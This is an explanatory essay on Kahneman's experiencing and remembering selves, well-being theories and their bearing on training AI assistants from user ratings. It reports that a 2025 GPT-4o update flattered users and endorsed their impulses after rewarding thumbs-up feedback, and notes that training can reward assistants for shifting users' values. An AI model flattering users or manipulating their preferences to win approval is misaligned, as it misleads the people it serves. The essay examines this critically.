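# Whether AI assistants should serve the experiencing self or the remembering self

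## The two selves and the measures that go with them

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the terms "experiencing self" and "remembering self" for two standpoints from which a person can judge the same stretch of life. The experiencing self is the person living each moment, who can be asked "How do you feel now?" The remembering self is the person looking back on an episode or a whole life, who can be asked "How was it?" Psychologists have measured since the early 1990s how the two answers, which often differ, diverge, and philosophers and economists argue about which one better shows how well someone's life is going.

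The argument now matters to the companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They train these programs partly on people's opinions of the replies, and those opinions can depend on when people are asked. A person in distress may want comfort now but later be glad to have been told something harder to hear, and a student may hate a tutoring session but value it by the end of term. A developer who wants to serve such people has to favour the earlier or the later judgment, combine the two, or let the user choose.

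Kahneman liked to explain the distinction with a story he had heard from a man in one of his audiences. The man had been loving a recording of a symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc produced a horrible screech, which he said ruined the whole experience. Kahneman disagreed. The man had already enjoyed half an hour or so of glorious music, and the screech could not change that. It had spoiled his memory of the symphony, and he felt robbed because the memory was the part he got to keep.

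The "selves" are a figure of speech, since the same man heard the record and complained about it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience* reports a lecture in which Kahneman described the experiencing self as the one that lives through each moment, and the remembering self as the one that keeps the memories and makes the decisions.

### Four kinds of utility, and life satisfaction

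Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, set out technical terms for the distinction. They began with two meanings of "utility". Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, used the word to refer to pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it to mean *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which an observer infers from what the person chooses. To show how the two can differ, Kahneman and colleagues imagined a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him even though one of them hurts him.

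Utility in Bentham's sense then splits according to when the person reports it. *Instant utility* is how good or bad a single moment feels. *Total utility* is the sum of instant utility over the whole length of an episode, so ten minutes at +3 count for twice as much as five. In symbols, if $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$ and the episode lasts $T$ minutes,

$$\text{total utility} = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt.$$

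*Remembered utility* is the overall rating the person gives the episode afterwards.

Adding moments up like this works only if the step from −6 to −5 is as large as the step from −2 to −1, and if zero marks a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues think the zero is the easier requirement to meet, and compare it with temperature. Someone who puts each hand in a different pail of warm water will, after a while, feel neither hot nor cold in either hand. Water at different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling.

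People report remembered utility themselves, but a researcher or a piece of software has to calculate total utility from their moment-by-moment experience, using rules that need their own defence. When people speak of the experiencing self's verdict on an episode, they mean the result of this calculation, which nobody reports or feels.

People do not seem to do this sum when they look back. Experiments with film clips, cold water and colonoscopies led Kahneman and colleagues to the *peak-end rule*, the finding that people rate a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its end. *Duration neglect* is the related finding that the length of an episode has little effect on how people later rate it, even though they may know how long it lasted.

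Researchers measure feelings in daily life in two main ways. In experience sampling, a phone or beeper prompts people at intervals through the day to record what they are doing and how they feel. In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as the commute or lunch, and rate how they felt during each; Kahneman and his collaborators tried it with about a thousand women in Texas. Day reconstruction is cheaper, but it relies on people's memory of the previous day. Statistical offices can collect similar data with a time-use diary. In the version in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of its survey guidelines, people rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant) as soon after it as they can.

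*Life satisfaction* is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. The standard question in the OECD guidelines is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. The instructions to interviewers specify a considered evaluation, not the respondent's mood. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) distinguishes life evaluation from affect (feelings at a particular time) and recommends that governments measure both.

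Life satisfaction belongs with the remembering self, because it is a judgment made on reflection, but it differs from remembered utility. A rating of a dental appointment summarises how the appointment felt, so a researcher can check it against a minute-by-minute record. When people rate their lives, they may be thinking about their marriage or whether they kept their promises, and no record of feelings could show that they were wrong. The peak-end rule is a finding about episodes, so it does not automatically apply to how people judge their lives.

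### Two unpleasant conversations

Suppose a user rates how a conversation with an assistant feels every minute, on a scale from −10 to +10. Conversation A lasts 20 minutes, each rated −6. Conversation B is the same 20 minutes followed by 10 more rated −2, which is still unpleasant but much less so.

| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 20 minutes at −6 | 20 minutes at −6, then 10 at −2 |
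| Total utility | 20 × (−6) = −120 | −120 + 10 × (−2) = −140 |
| Peak-end score | (−6 + −6) / 2 = −6 | (−6 + −2) / 2 = −4 |

A is better by total utility, because B contains everything bad in A plus ten more unpleasant minutes. Under the peak-end rule, the user will remember B as the better conversation, because its worst moment was no worse than A's and its ending was milder. If people choose what to repeat by how they remember it, the user will also pick B over A next time, despite the extra unpleasant minutes.

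The verdict in favour of A rests on weaker assumptions than the arithmetic suggests. Kahneman and colleagues derive the general result from two modest conditions: adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged, and making a moment feel better never lowers the total. If A continued for ten more minutes at exactly 0, it would therefore be worth the same. B matches this longer version for 20 minutes and falls below it for the last ten, so B cannot be worth more than A. The argument doesn't assume that −6 is three times as bad as −2. Someone who has seen the whole record and still thinks B was the better conversation has to reject one of the two conditions or hold that something besides the feeling of each moment matters.

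Doubling A to 40 minutes at −6 takes its total utility to −240 but leaves its peak-end score at −6, which is an example of duration neglect. A pleasant conversation of 30 minutes at +5 has a total of 150. Adding five minutes at +2 raises the total to 160 but lowers the peak-end score from 5 to 3.5. A developer who cared only about memories would therefore want painful conversations to ease off gradually and enjoyable ones to end at their peak. One who cared only about the total would end painful conversations as soon as possible and let enjoyable ones continue for as long as they were still enjoyable.

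It would be rash to expect real conversations to obey the formula exactly. The experiments behind the rule used short episodes in which people mostly sat and underwent something, and each episode was either pleasant throughout or unpleasant throughout. A user in a conversation is doing things, and a conversation can be miserable at the start and delightful by the end. (The symphony with its screech is a mixed episode too, so strictly it illustrates the distinction between the selves better than it illustrates the rule.)

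### Ratings as training data

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each reply, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The *training target* is the quantity that this process increases.

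People's ratings are one source of the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and say which they prefer, and the developer typically trains a second model to predict those preferences and uses its predictions as the reward. Developers can also use clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They combine this feedback with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, but approval can still get too much weight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model that added a reward signal from thumbs data, among other changes, and the model began flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

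"Short-term" and "long-term" are loose terms here, because a developer can ask for a rating at almost any point, such as after each reply, at the end of the conversation, or weeks later. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) works at the level of single replies, with an automated judge that predicts how satisfied a particular user will be with a particular reply on a scale from 1 to 5. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that current methods rely largely on feedback given during the interaction or immediately after it, before the user has acted on anything the assistant said.

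A rating of each reply corresponds only roughly to instant utility, and a rating at the end only roughly to remembered utility. A thumbs-up is a judgement about a reply, and a user can give one to a reply that was painful to read because it was right. Ratings at the end do resemble the remembering self's judgements in that later turns seem to count for more. When the crowdworkers in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) rated a chatbot's individual replies and then the whole conversation, the ratings of later replies tended to predict the overall rating more strongly, a possible sign of recency bias. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn carried more weight than the turns before it. But both studies measured opinions of quality, and users may be sensible to give the last turn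 extra weight, since in a conversation with a task it is often where they find out whether they will get what they came for.

### Why a later verdict differs from an earlier one

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to accept a job in another city. She rates the conversation 8 out of 10 when it ends, but 5 six weeks later. At least three things could explain the drop, and they call for different responses from anyone who wants to train on her ratings.

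Her memory may have reweighted the episode. She enjoyed most of the conversation, but she now judges all of it by an awkward exchange near the end. She has learned nothing new about the job or the advice.

Or she may have learned that the rents the assistant called affordable aren't. An early rating of advice is partly a forecast, and hers was too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with an online shopping exercise. Participants questioned a chatbot to find out whether products met a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. For one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into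 account, the average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The first chatbot had given its customers too favorable an impression of the products. Fading memory is a poor explanation of the drop, because both groups went through the same steps with the same short gap between ratings.

The third possibility is that her values have changed. She remembers the conversation accurately and the job is as the assistant described it, but she now cares more about living near her parents than about her career, so advice that once seemed wise now seems shallow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the general problem. Standard training methods assume that a person's preferences don't change, and when they do, it is unclear whether an assistant should satisfy the past, present or future ones. The assistant may also have caused some of the change, and several common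 training practices reward it for doing so.

Kahneman's remembering self covers only the case where memory has reweighted an episode. In that case, the person giving the later verdict has less information about how the episode felt than they had at the time. Someone who has since seen the outcome, however, knows more about whether the advice was any good. A defender of the experiencing self can accept the shoppers' second ratings without conceding anything to memory, since a bad purchase will bring unpleasant moments of its own, and those count too. Where the person's values have changed, neither verdict has to rest on a mistake.

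Delayed ratings from real use tend to mix all this together. Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots, and to rate them again when a related email arrived. They obtained 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. The sample is very small, and only the shift in trust was statistically significant, but the interviews help explain why ratings changed. Participants mostly described finding things out after the conversation. One, a realtor, had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another, a doctoral student, had instead become a stricter judge. Answering the same survey questions repeatedly had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she decided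 to take its approval less seriously. She had not learned of any outcome, and there is no sign that her memory had faded.

A developer who has only the two numbers, 8 and then 5, cannot tell these cases apart. To detect reweighted memory, the developer needs a record of how the conversation felt at the time. To detect the effect of outcomes, the developer needs to know something about what the user has found out since. A change of values is the hardest to establish, because the obvious method is to ask the user, who already holds the new values when answering.

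## The case for counting every moment of experience

The argument for siding with the experiencing self starts from hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life better or worse for the person living it. Bentham wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that nature has placed humanity under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which determine both what people do and what they ought to do. If hedonism is true, every pleasant or unpleasant moment counts towards how well a person's life goes, even if they later forget it.

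Bentham also explained how to do the counting, in a chapter called *Value of a Lot of Pleasure or Pain, How to Be Measured*. He made the value of a pleasure depend on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. To judge an act, he added up the pleasures it produces, both immediate and later, and subtracted the pains. A pleasure likely to bring further pleasures has what he called fecundity, and one unlikely to bring pains has purity. He didn't expect anyone to do this calculation before every decision, but he thought people already came close to it when they saw their own interests clearly. For instance, they value land more the longer they will have it.

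Kahneman and colleagues describe a machine that the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined in 1881. It would measure a person's pleasure from moment to moment and trace it as a curve on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line, which is the integral that defines total utility. This measurement would not depend on asking the person afterwards how the day had been.

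### Why choices cannot be the measure

Twentieth-century economists mostly gave up on measuring pleasure because they believed that nobody can observe another person's feelings and that nobody needs to. They reasoned that rational people who care about their feelings will choose whatever makes them feel best, so economists could infer utility from people's choices.

The man with amnesia and two toasters is a counterexample to the second reason. Anyone in the kitchen would see him gasp and snatch his hand away from the left toaster. But his choices don't reflect the pain, because they depend on what he expects, and he can't expect a shock he doesn't remember.

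Kahneman and colleagues suspect that people with ordinary memories are more like him than economists assume. People can learn from experience to maximise only the utility they remember, so if memory distorts an experience, later choices will reflect the distortion. In one of their experiments, most people chose to repeat the longer of two painful immersions in cold water. People are also poor at forecasting their feelings. In a pair of experiments, volunteers poorly predicted how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated exposure. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) trace such errors to people underestimating how far they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerating the importance of whatever they are attending to at the moment.

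Kahneman and colleagues point out that psychologists have long measured perceived loudness and temperature, which are just as private as pleasure. The pleasure people report from a sugar solution and the pain they report from an electric shock vary in an orderly way with the strength of the solution or shock, and the pattern is similar from person to person.

Bentham would not have agreed with all of this. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, notes that the classical utilitarians treated people's choices as a direct measure of their pleasure, and that Bentham was willing to measure a pleasure by the sum of money a person would enjoy equally. Kahneman kept Bentham's measure of how good an experience is, but not his confidence that people choose the best one.

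### From moments to a total

It is one thing to say that every moment counts and another to say that the moments add up. Kahneman and colleagues derive the adding-up from three axioms, the first two of which were enough to rank conversation A above conversation B:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
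3. Replacing one stretch of an experience with a better stretch makes the whole experience better.

They prove that, given some technical conditions, anyone who accepts all three must rank experiences by

$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility as before, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and has $v(0)=0$. Anyone who ranks experiences this way also satisfies the axioms.

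A person's ratings may put moments in the right order without showing how far apart they are, so the function $v$ converts the ratings into amounts that can be added. A ranking of experiences determines $v$ except for the choice of unit. The plain sum used so far is the special case $v(u)=u$. To get it, Kahneman and colleagues must also assume that if two experiences both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, whichever was better stays better.

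The proof divides an experience into equal slices. The third axiom implies *separability*, the assumption that the value of one stretch of experience does not depend on what came before or after it. Given separability, an older theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman shows that each slice can be given a score so that the scores add up to the value of the whole. Under the first axiom, ten minutes at −6 is exactly as bad whether it stands alone or has ten neutral minutes before or after it. A bad slice therefore counts the same wherever it falls, so one scoring function works for all the slices, and as they get thinner the sum becomes the integral. The value of the whole then depends only on the time spent at each level of feeling, regardless of the order of moments.

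A rule that scores every experience by its worst moment, or 0 if no moment was worse than neutral, satisfies the first two axioms, since neutral minutes don't change the worst moment and an improvement can't make it worse. Yet the rule ignores duration. Conversations A and B tie at −6, and twenty hours at −6 are no worse than twenty minutes. The rule breaks only the third axiom. If B's last ten minutes rise from −2 to −1, that stretch has become better, but the score of the whole conversation stays at −6. So anyone who accepts the first two axioms and still thinks length is irrelevant must reject the third.

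Kahneman and colleagues apply separability to feelings and agree that it is unreasonable for activities. In their example, whether a strenuous walk or a book is the better way to spend an afternoon depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or sitting at a computer. After tennis, the walk might feel like a +1 and the book like a +4; after the computer, the walk might be a +5 and the book a +2. These numbers already include the morning's effect, so anyone who has them can evaluate the afternoon without knowing what happened earlier.

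This defence requires the ratings to reflect everything about the past and the expected future that affects how good the present is. It also doesn't settle whether the order of moments matters in itself. Two lives could contain the same moments in opposite orders, one climbing from misery to joy and the other sinking from joy to misery. A defender of the experiencing self will say that the ratings already include the hope felt during the climb and the bitterness felt during the fall. If the ratings still match with those feelings included, the defender sees nothing that could make one life better, because neither contains any feeling that the other lacks. Many people think one life could still be better, and the philosopher David Velleman bases an argument against adding up moments on that thought.

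### What memories are worth

Memories can still have value on this view. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood distinguishes what is good for someone in itself from what is derivatively good for them because of its connection to something else. A visit to the dentist is derivatively good, since it wouldn't benefit a person with no teeth. For a hedonist, the value of a memory is also derivative and depends on the feelings it brings.

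Those feelings can add up to a lot. When Kahneman and colleagues give an example of an outcome that stretches over time, they choose a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. Read describes a party whose effects begin with the excitement of the invitation, continue through the evening and go on, once the hangover has passed, as fond recollections that fade but never quite reach zero. He separates two things that memory does. It can serve as a yardstick, when someone asks what the symphony was like and the listener gives a verdict, and it can also bring the event back and make the person feel something now. Only the second adds to total utility. The man with the scratched record may have been wrong that the screech ruined his half-hour of music, but if he fumed about it for a week, the fuming was as real as the music. (Read suggests that he may have enjoyed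 it. People can get a good deal of pleasure out of recalling bad experiences.)

Recollections can reverse the ranking of the two earlier conversations. Suppose the user recalls conversation A, which stopped while she was still at −6, for a total of 30 minutes at −1 over the following days. She never recalls conversation B, which ended more gently.

| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
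| The conversation itself | −120 | −140 |
| Painful recollection | 30 × (−1) = −30 | 0 |
| Total utility | −150 | −140 |

B is now the better conversation by the experiencing self's standard. The remembering self preferred B all along, but that preference doesn't affect the result. If the painful recollections had lasted only 15 minutes, A would have totalled −135 and been the better conversation, however much the user preferred B in retrospect. The totals are equal at 20 minutes of recollection.

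The new result is also less secure than the old one. When only the conversations counted, B could not come out ahead of A for any function $v$. Now the comparison is between 30 minutes at −1 and 10 minutes at −2, and A wins if a moment at −2 is more than three times as bad as a moment at −1. To weigh a short, sharp pain against a long, dull one, we need to know how far apart the ratings are as well as their order.

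### One scale for every feeling

That need makes it more pressing to ask whether all feelings fit on one scale. Bentham listed fourteen simple kinds of pleasure, including those of wealth, piety and malevolence, and thirteen simple kinds of pain, and he believed they could all be weighed against each other. Read is prepared to believe this too, but doubts that any instrument now in use does it. Kahneman's colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity, and it is far from clear that a pain scale measured those feelings.

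In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman says he thinks the brain continuously evaluates whether things are good or bad. He concedes that separate systems seem to handle the good and the bad, and that both can be active at once, but he still finds it useful to describe each moment by a single value. He also says that a purely hedonic concept of instant utility will not be rich enough.

The theorem requires that people can compare moments, not that all pleasures share some ingredient. People can often compare moments that feel nothing alike. Most would rather have the relief of crying in front of a friend than the irritation of a traffic jam. The harder problem is the rate of exchange between intensity and time. Five minutes of joy and fifty minutes of boredom are good on balance only if the joy is more than ten times as far above neutral as the boredom is below it, in the units that $v$ supplies.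 The person can report joy while joyful and boredom while bored, but neither report contains that ratio. Somebody has to consider the two stretches together and judge whether the joy made up for the boredom. That person judges from outside both moments, as the remembering self does, though with an accurate record. So the experiencing self cannot work out its total on its own, at least when an experience mixes pleasure with pain.

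### The experience machine, and what people prefer

Solving the measurement problem would not answer a different objection, that feelings are not all that matters to people. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library and, once inside, takes them for reality. If total utility were all that is good for her, she ought to get in. Nozick thought she would refuse, because people want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody manufactured. He later described a man who takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, and never learns that the critics snicker at his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few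 parents would want their child to have that life, even though it is pleasant.

Most people do refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants declined in a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, and 71% in another study that used a shorter version of the story. Hedonists reply that many of those who declined weren't answering the question. About a third of those in Weijers's study ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

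That reply is weaker than it seems. Of every 100 participants, 84 declined and 16 did not. Leaving out a third of the 84 gives roughly 55 against 16, so more than three-quarters of the remainder still chose reality. A more damaging reply, in Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, attributes the refusals mainly to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. If that is right, people who learned that they had been in a machine all along should be reluctant to leave it. This matters because a majority valuing contact with reality doesn't prove that such contact is good in itself. At most, its being good is the best explanation of why so many people value it, and that inference becomes weaker as rival explanations become more plausible.

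But Nozick's case does not support the remembering self. The woman in the tank can look back on her novel and her friendships with complete satisfaction. If the case refutes the view that only feelings count, it equally refutes any view on which her own judgment, made without knowing about the tank, settles how well her life has gone.

Hausman (2010) argues that economists should keep measuring welfare by how far people get what they prefer, because "happiness" is too ambiguous and the objections to identifying it with welfare are too serious. Among the measures it criticizes is the sum of momentary pleasures. Defenders of Kahneman's view can answer that preferences rest on distorted memories and bad forecasts, and that the man with amnesia still suffers an electric shock when he gets exactly what he prefers.

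But the two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Mistakes of memory and forecasting show that people's choices are poor evidence of what will make them happy, but not that happiness is all a person has reason to want. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, or at least the van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master painting and got no reward for it. He might have known that an unremarkable life would be more pleasant and still have preferred his own. He would have made no forecasting error, and a more accurate record of his misery would give him a reason to change his mind only if he already agreed that misery was what counted.

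### Where an episode ends

Read's main doubt is about what a researcher must do to show that a person mistakenly chose the worse of two episodes. The researcher has to measure everything the person felt during each episode, and has to be able to separate the episode from the rest of the person's life. Read's test is whether the episode could be added to any life without changing the rest of it, and he has not been able to think of one that passes. Colonoscopies fail because people can remember them long afterward. He had a painful one as a doctoral student, and he reports that the memory still makes him double up in fear and that he can recall what he ate that day.

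However long a researcher measures, some effects will fall outside the period measured unless it covers the whole life. Edgeworth saw this, and wanted his machine's curve added up "from the present to the infinitely future time". Read provisionally concludes that the method may apply to very few episodes, or even none.

The objection would be fatal if the method had to put an absolute value on an episode, but comparing two options requires knowing only where they differ, because by the third axiom whatever they have in common cancels out. To rank conversations A and B, we need to know only whether A's aftermath is worse than B's by more than 20 points. Where the aftermath is slight, or much the same either way, a short record may be enough. But when someone is deciding in a conversation whether to leave a husband or take a job, what follows will far outweigh whatever she felt in the half-hour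 itself, and there Read's doubt seems right.

Kahneman and colleagues limited their theory from the start to situations in which "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant criterion, a set they thought was "certainly not empty". They did not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are the only masters. Read finds this unsettling in a paper called *Back to Bentham?*, since the judgment that experience matters was the foundation of everything for Bentham. The limit does make their position easier to defend, because the van Gogh of legend is no counterexample to a theory that was never meant to cover him. But the theorem then shows only how to add up experience once someone has decided, on other grounds, that experience is what matters in a given case. An uncomfortable medical procedure is a good candidate for such a case, because the patient has no stake in the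 discomfort beyond wanting less of it.

### What an assistant would have to do

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that economists can think of total utility as the quantity a benevolent planner would try to maximise. An assistant built on this view would be such a planner for one person. It would give full weight to the hours after a conversation, so it would not try to make each conversation as pleasant as possible. Kahneman and colleagues give an hour of a given feeling the same value whenever it happens, whereas Bentham gave a pleasure more value if it was nearer. Half an hour at −3 spent on an overdue tax return subtracts 90 points from the total, and is worth it if it spares the user more than 90 minutes of worry at −1.

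The developer would need users to report their feelings during the conversation. Asking them to do so might do little harm, since in several of the studies reviewed by Kahneman and colleagues, reporting feelings in real time had little or no effect on people's later overall ratings. Where constant questions would be a nuisance, they suggest asking afterwards, as separate questions, how long the episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers accounts for duration, which a single overall rating tends to leave out. If every moment counts, the assistant would have a reason to add ten mildly unpleasant minutes to a painful conversation only if this spared the user enough painful recollection to outweigh them.

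Flattery is a more awkward case for the hedonist. Suppose a user shows the assistant a bad novel, and false praise would make her happy for weeks. A hedonist can object that she will probably send it to publishers and be miserable when they reject it, and in most cases that is a good objection. But if she never means to show the novel to anyone else, the objection no longer applies, and she is in the position of Nozick's deceived artist. A developer who thinks the assistant should still be honest with her needs a reason that doesn't depend on her feelings.

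The view also would not by itself entitle an assistant to overrule anyone. Kahneman and colleagues say they do not aim to support paternalism. They reject the argument that people should be left to decide because they generally know what is good for them, but they think the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are sounder reasons for leaving people's decisions alone. An assistant could warn the man with amnesia about the left-hand toaster every morning, but a record of his pain would not be enough to justify locking the toaster away against his wishes.

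## The case for how satisfied people are with their lives

A painter might be poor, repeatedly rejected by galleries and miserable most days. He could retrain as an accountant and feel better, but he has thought about it and believes his life would be worse, because he wants to spend it painting. If accountancy really would bring him more pleasure and less pain, a hedonist has to say that he is wrong about his own good. He is right according to the life satisfaction theory, on which a life goes well for someone to the extent that they judge it to be going well.

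The philosopher Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, uses the painter to show why the theory attracts people, although he rejects it. Its best-known defender, L. W. Sumner, argued in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) for a theory on which "the subject's point of view on her life is authoritative". Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it, and it seems odd that something could make her better off if she sees nothing good in it. If she is the authority on what makes her life go well, her life is going as well as she judges it to be.

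This argument depends on the judgement, not on the warm feeling that may come with it. Plant (2025) explains why in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* If being satisfied with one's life were good because it feels good, then every other pleasant feeling, such as the enjoyment of a good lunch, would be good for the same reason, and the theory would become hedonism.

The theory also lets people change their minds about the past. Plant describes someone who enjoyed spending their student years at parties and was very satisfied with life at the time. Decades later, now rather puritanical, they conclude that their life was going badly back then. Plant considers this freedom part of the theory's appeal, but it leaves one person with two conflicting judgments of the same years. If we accept the student's judgment, the older person has no authority over their own past. If we accept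 the older person's, how well the student was doing depended on a change of heart decades later.

### The judgement of a better-informed self

Sumner accepts a person's judgement of her life only if she is adequately informed and reached the judgement without being manipulated. On his theory, someone is not doing well if she is satisfied only because she doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful, and would be deeply dissatisfied if she found out. The same condition also excludes the judgement of Nozick's artist, who was proud of a marriage and a reputation that he did not have.

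In *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness*, Suikkanen (2011) replaces the person's own judgement with that of an idealised version of her. His theory explains what it takes to be happy over a period such as a decade. He distinguishes this happiness from well-being, so using the theory to say what is good for someone means extending it.

Suikkanen starts from a dilemma posed by the philosopher Fred Feldman about a character called Timmy, who is cheerful, always busy with things he enjoys, and never thinks about his life as a whole. If happiness requires an actual judgement about his life, Timmy isn't happy, because he has never made one. If it depends instead on the judgement he would make if he stopped to think, he might still not count as happy, because thinking about his life might depress him so much that he would call all of it worthless. That seems the wrong verdict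 on a cheerful man. Suikkanen adds the case of racing drivers, who might crash if they began to reflect on their lives while driving.

But making Timmy reflect changes the life he is supposed to be judging. Suikkanen borrows a solution from the philosopher Michael Smith, who had met the same problem when explaining what makes an action desirable. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that she will hit her opponent if she goes to shake hands. A fully rational version of her would be calm and would shake hands, but it would be a bad idea for the angry player to try. Smith therefore asks what the rational version would want the angry player to do, which is to stay away from her opponent.

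Suikkanen similarly imagines an adviser who is a better-informed and more rational Timmy. The adviser knows what Timmy likes, wants and values, draws up the best plan for his life, and compares it with his actual life. Timmy is happy to the degree that the adviser would judge the two to match. The adviser knows that reflection would make Timmy miserable and leaves it out of the plan, so Timmy counts as happy.

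The adviser would also know if someone was in Nozick's experience machine. Her life there would fall short of the plan if she wanted to have real friends and to write a real novel, but it might not if she valued the experiences more than anything genuine.

Plant objects that a hypothetical, fully rational person is not the real one. If the rational version would want to go to the opera and the real person would not, it is unclear why the rational version should have authority. The objection has less force against the simplest version of Suikkanen's theory, in which the adviser uses only the person's own wants and values and adds better information. But those wants conflict, and somebody has to decide how to weigh them. Suikkanen allows for an adviser who satisfies as many of them as possible, and for one who considers only the strongest and most deeply held. The person has chosen neither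 rule, yet she could be happy by one and unhappy by the other.

### How Kahneman changed his mind

Kahneman came to take life satisfaction seriously for a different reason. In 1999 he still held that people answer questions about their satisfaction using mental shortcuts, each with its own biases. He later recalled that he had thought of experience as the reality and of people's opinions about it as biased judgement. Well-being researchers were mostly asking about life satisfaction, so he set out to redo their work by measuring experience, and expected completely different results.

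By 2005 Kahneman had given up the view that evaluations are only a flawed measure of experience. *Living, and thinking about it*, which he wrote with Riis, argues that evaluations matter in their own right, because they affect decisions and because people "care deeply about the narrative of their life". It recommends measuring both experience and evaluations. In an interview with Sam Harris, *Thinking about Thinking* (2011), Kahneman gave as his reason that people seem to care much more about reaching their goals than about feeling happy, and that a definition of well-being that ignores their goals is "not tenable". But he thought it was also untenable to focus only on satisfaction. If two people are equally satisfied with their lives, and one is almost always smiling while the other is mostly miserable, he did not see how anyone could ignore the difference.

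In 2018 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* ran an interview under a headline saying that Kahneman had given up on happiness. In a passage that the blog Conversable Economist quotes, he said he had gradually become convinced "that people don't want to be happy", at least in the sense of feeling good here and now. They want to be satisfied with their lives and with the story they tell about them. He told the economist Tyler Cowen much the same in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), and gave it as one of his reasons for leaving the field. (Cowen asked which of the two he had maximised in his own life. "Neither," he said.)

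In a public conversation in July 2022 with Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, who directs the Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford, Kahneman said he had given up on happiness "as the solution" but had not adopted life evaluation in its place, as many people had thought. He said his theory of well-being didn't correspond to what people wanted for themselves. That baffled him, he couldn't see how to resolve it, and he moved on to other things.

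A defender of life satisfaction can cite Kahneman for a claim about what people want. To reach a conclusion about what is good for them, the defender also needs something like Sumner's premise about authority, which Kahneman never endorsed.

### Where the two measures come apart

The argument matters in practice because people's satisfaction with their lives is only partly related to how they feel from day to day. In their day reconstruction study of 1,018 Texas women, Kahneman and his collaborators found a correlation of 0.38 between life satisfaction and how the women had felt during the day, which means the two measures share about 14% of their variation. Household income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment of the day. In his conversation with De Neve, Kahneman said that satisfaction goes with conventional success, whereas happiness depends mainly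 on spending time with people one likes.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because one day is a very small sample of a life. A woman who usually feels wonderful may have had a migraine on the day she described. Suppose that life satisfaction perfectly matched a woman's usual feelings, and that the correlation was only 0.38 because single days vary so much. Income should then correlate with the day's feelings at about 0.38 × 0.20, or 0.08. In a sample of a thousand people, that is too close to the observed 0.05 for the difference to mean much. The correlations alone therefore don't rule out this extreme case, though it is hard to believe that a day is such a poor guide to how someone usually feels.

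Research on unemployment gets around this problem by comparing group averages, in which one person's migraine and another's lucky day tend to cancel out. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than employed people. Yet Knabe, Rätzel, Schöb and Weimann, using day reconstruction in 2010, found that the two groups' days were about equally pleasant on average. The unemployed felt worse than the employed when doing similar things, but they spent no time at work, which people tend to enjoy less than their other activities. Several later studies with similar methods found the same.

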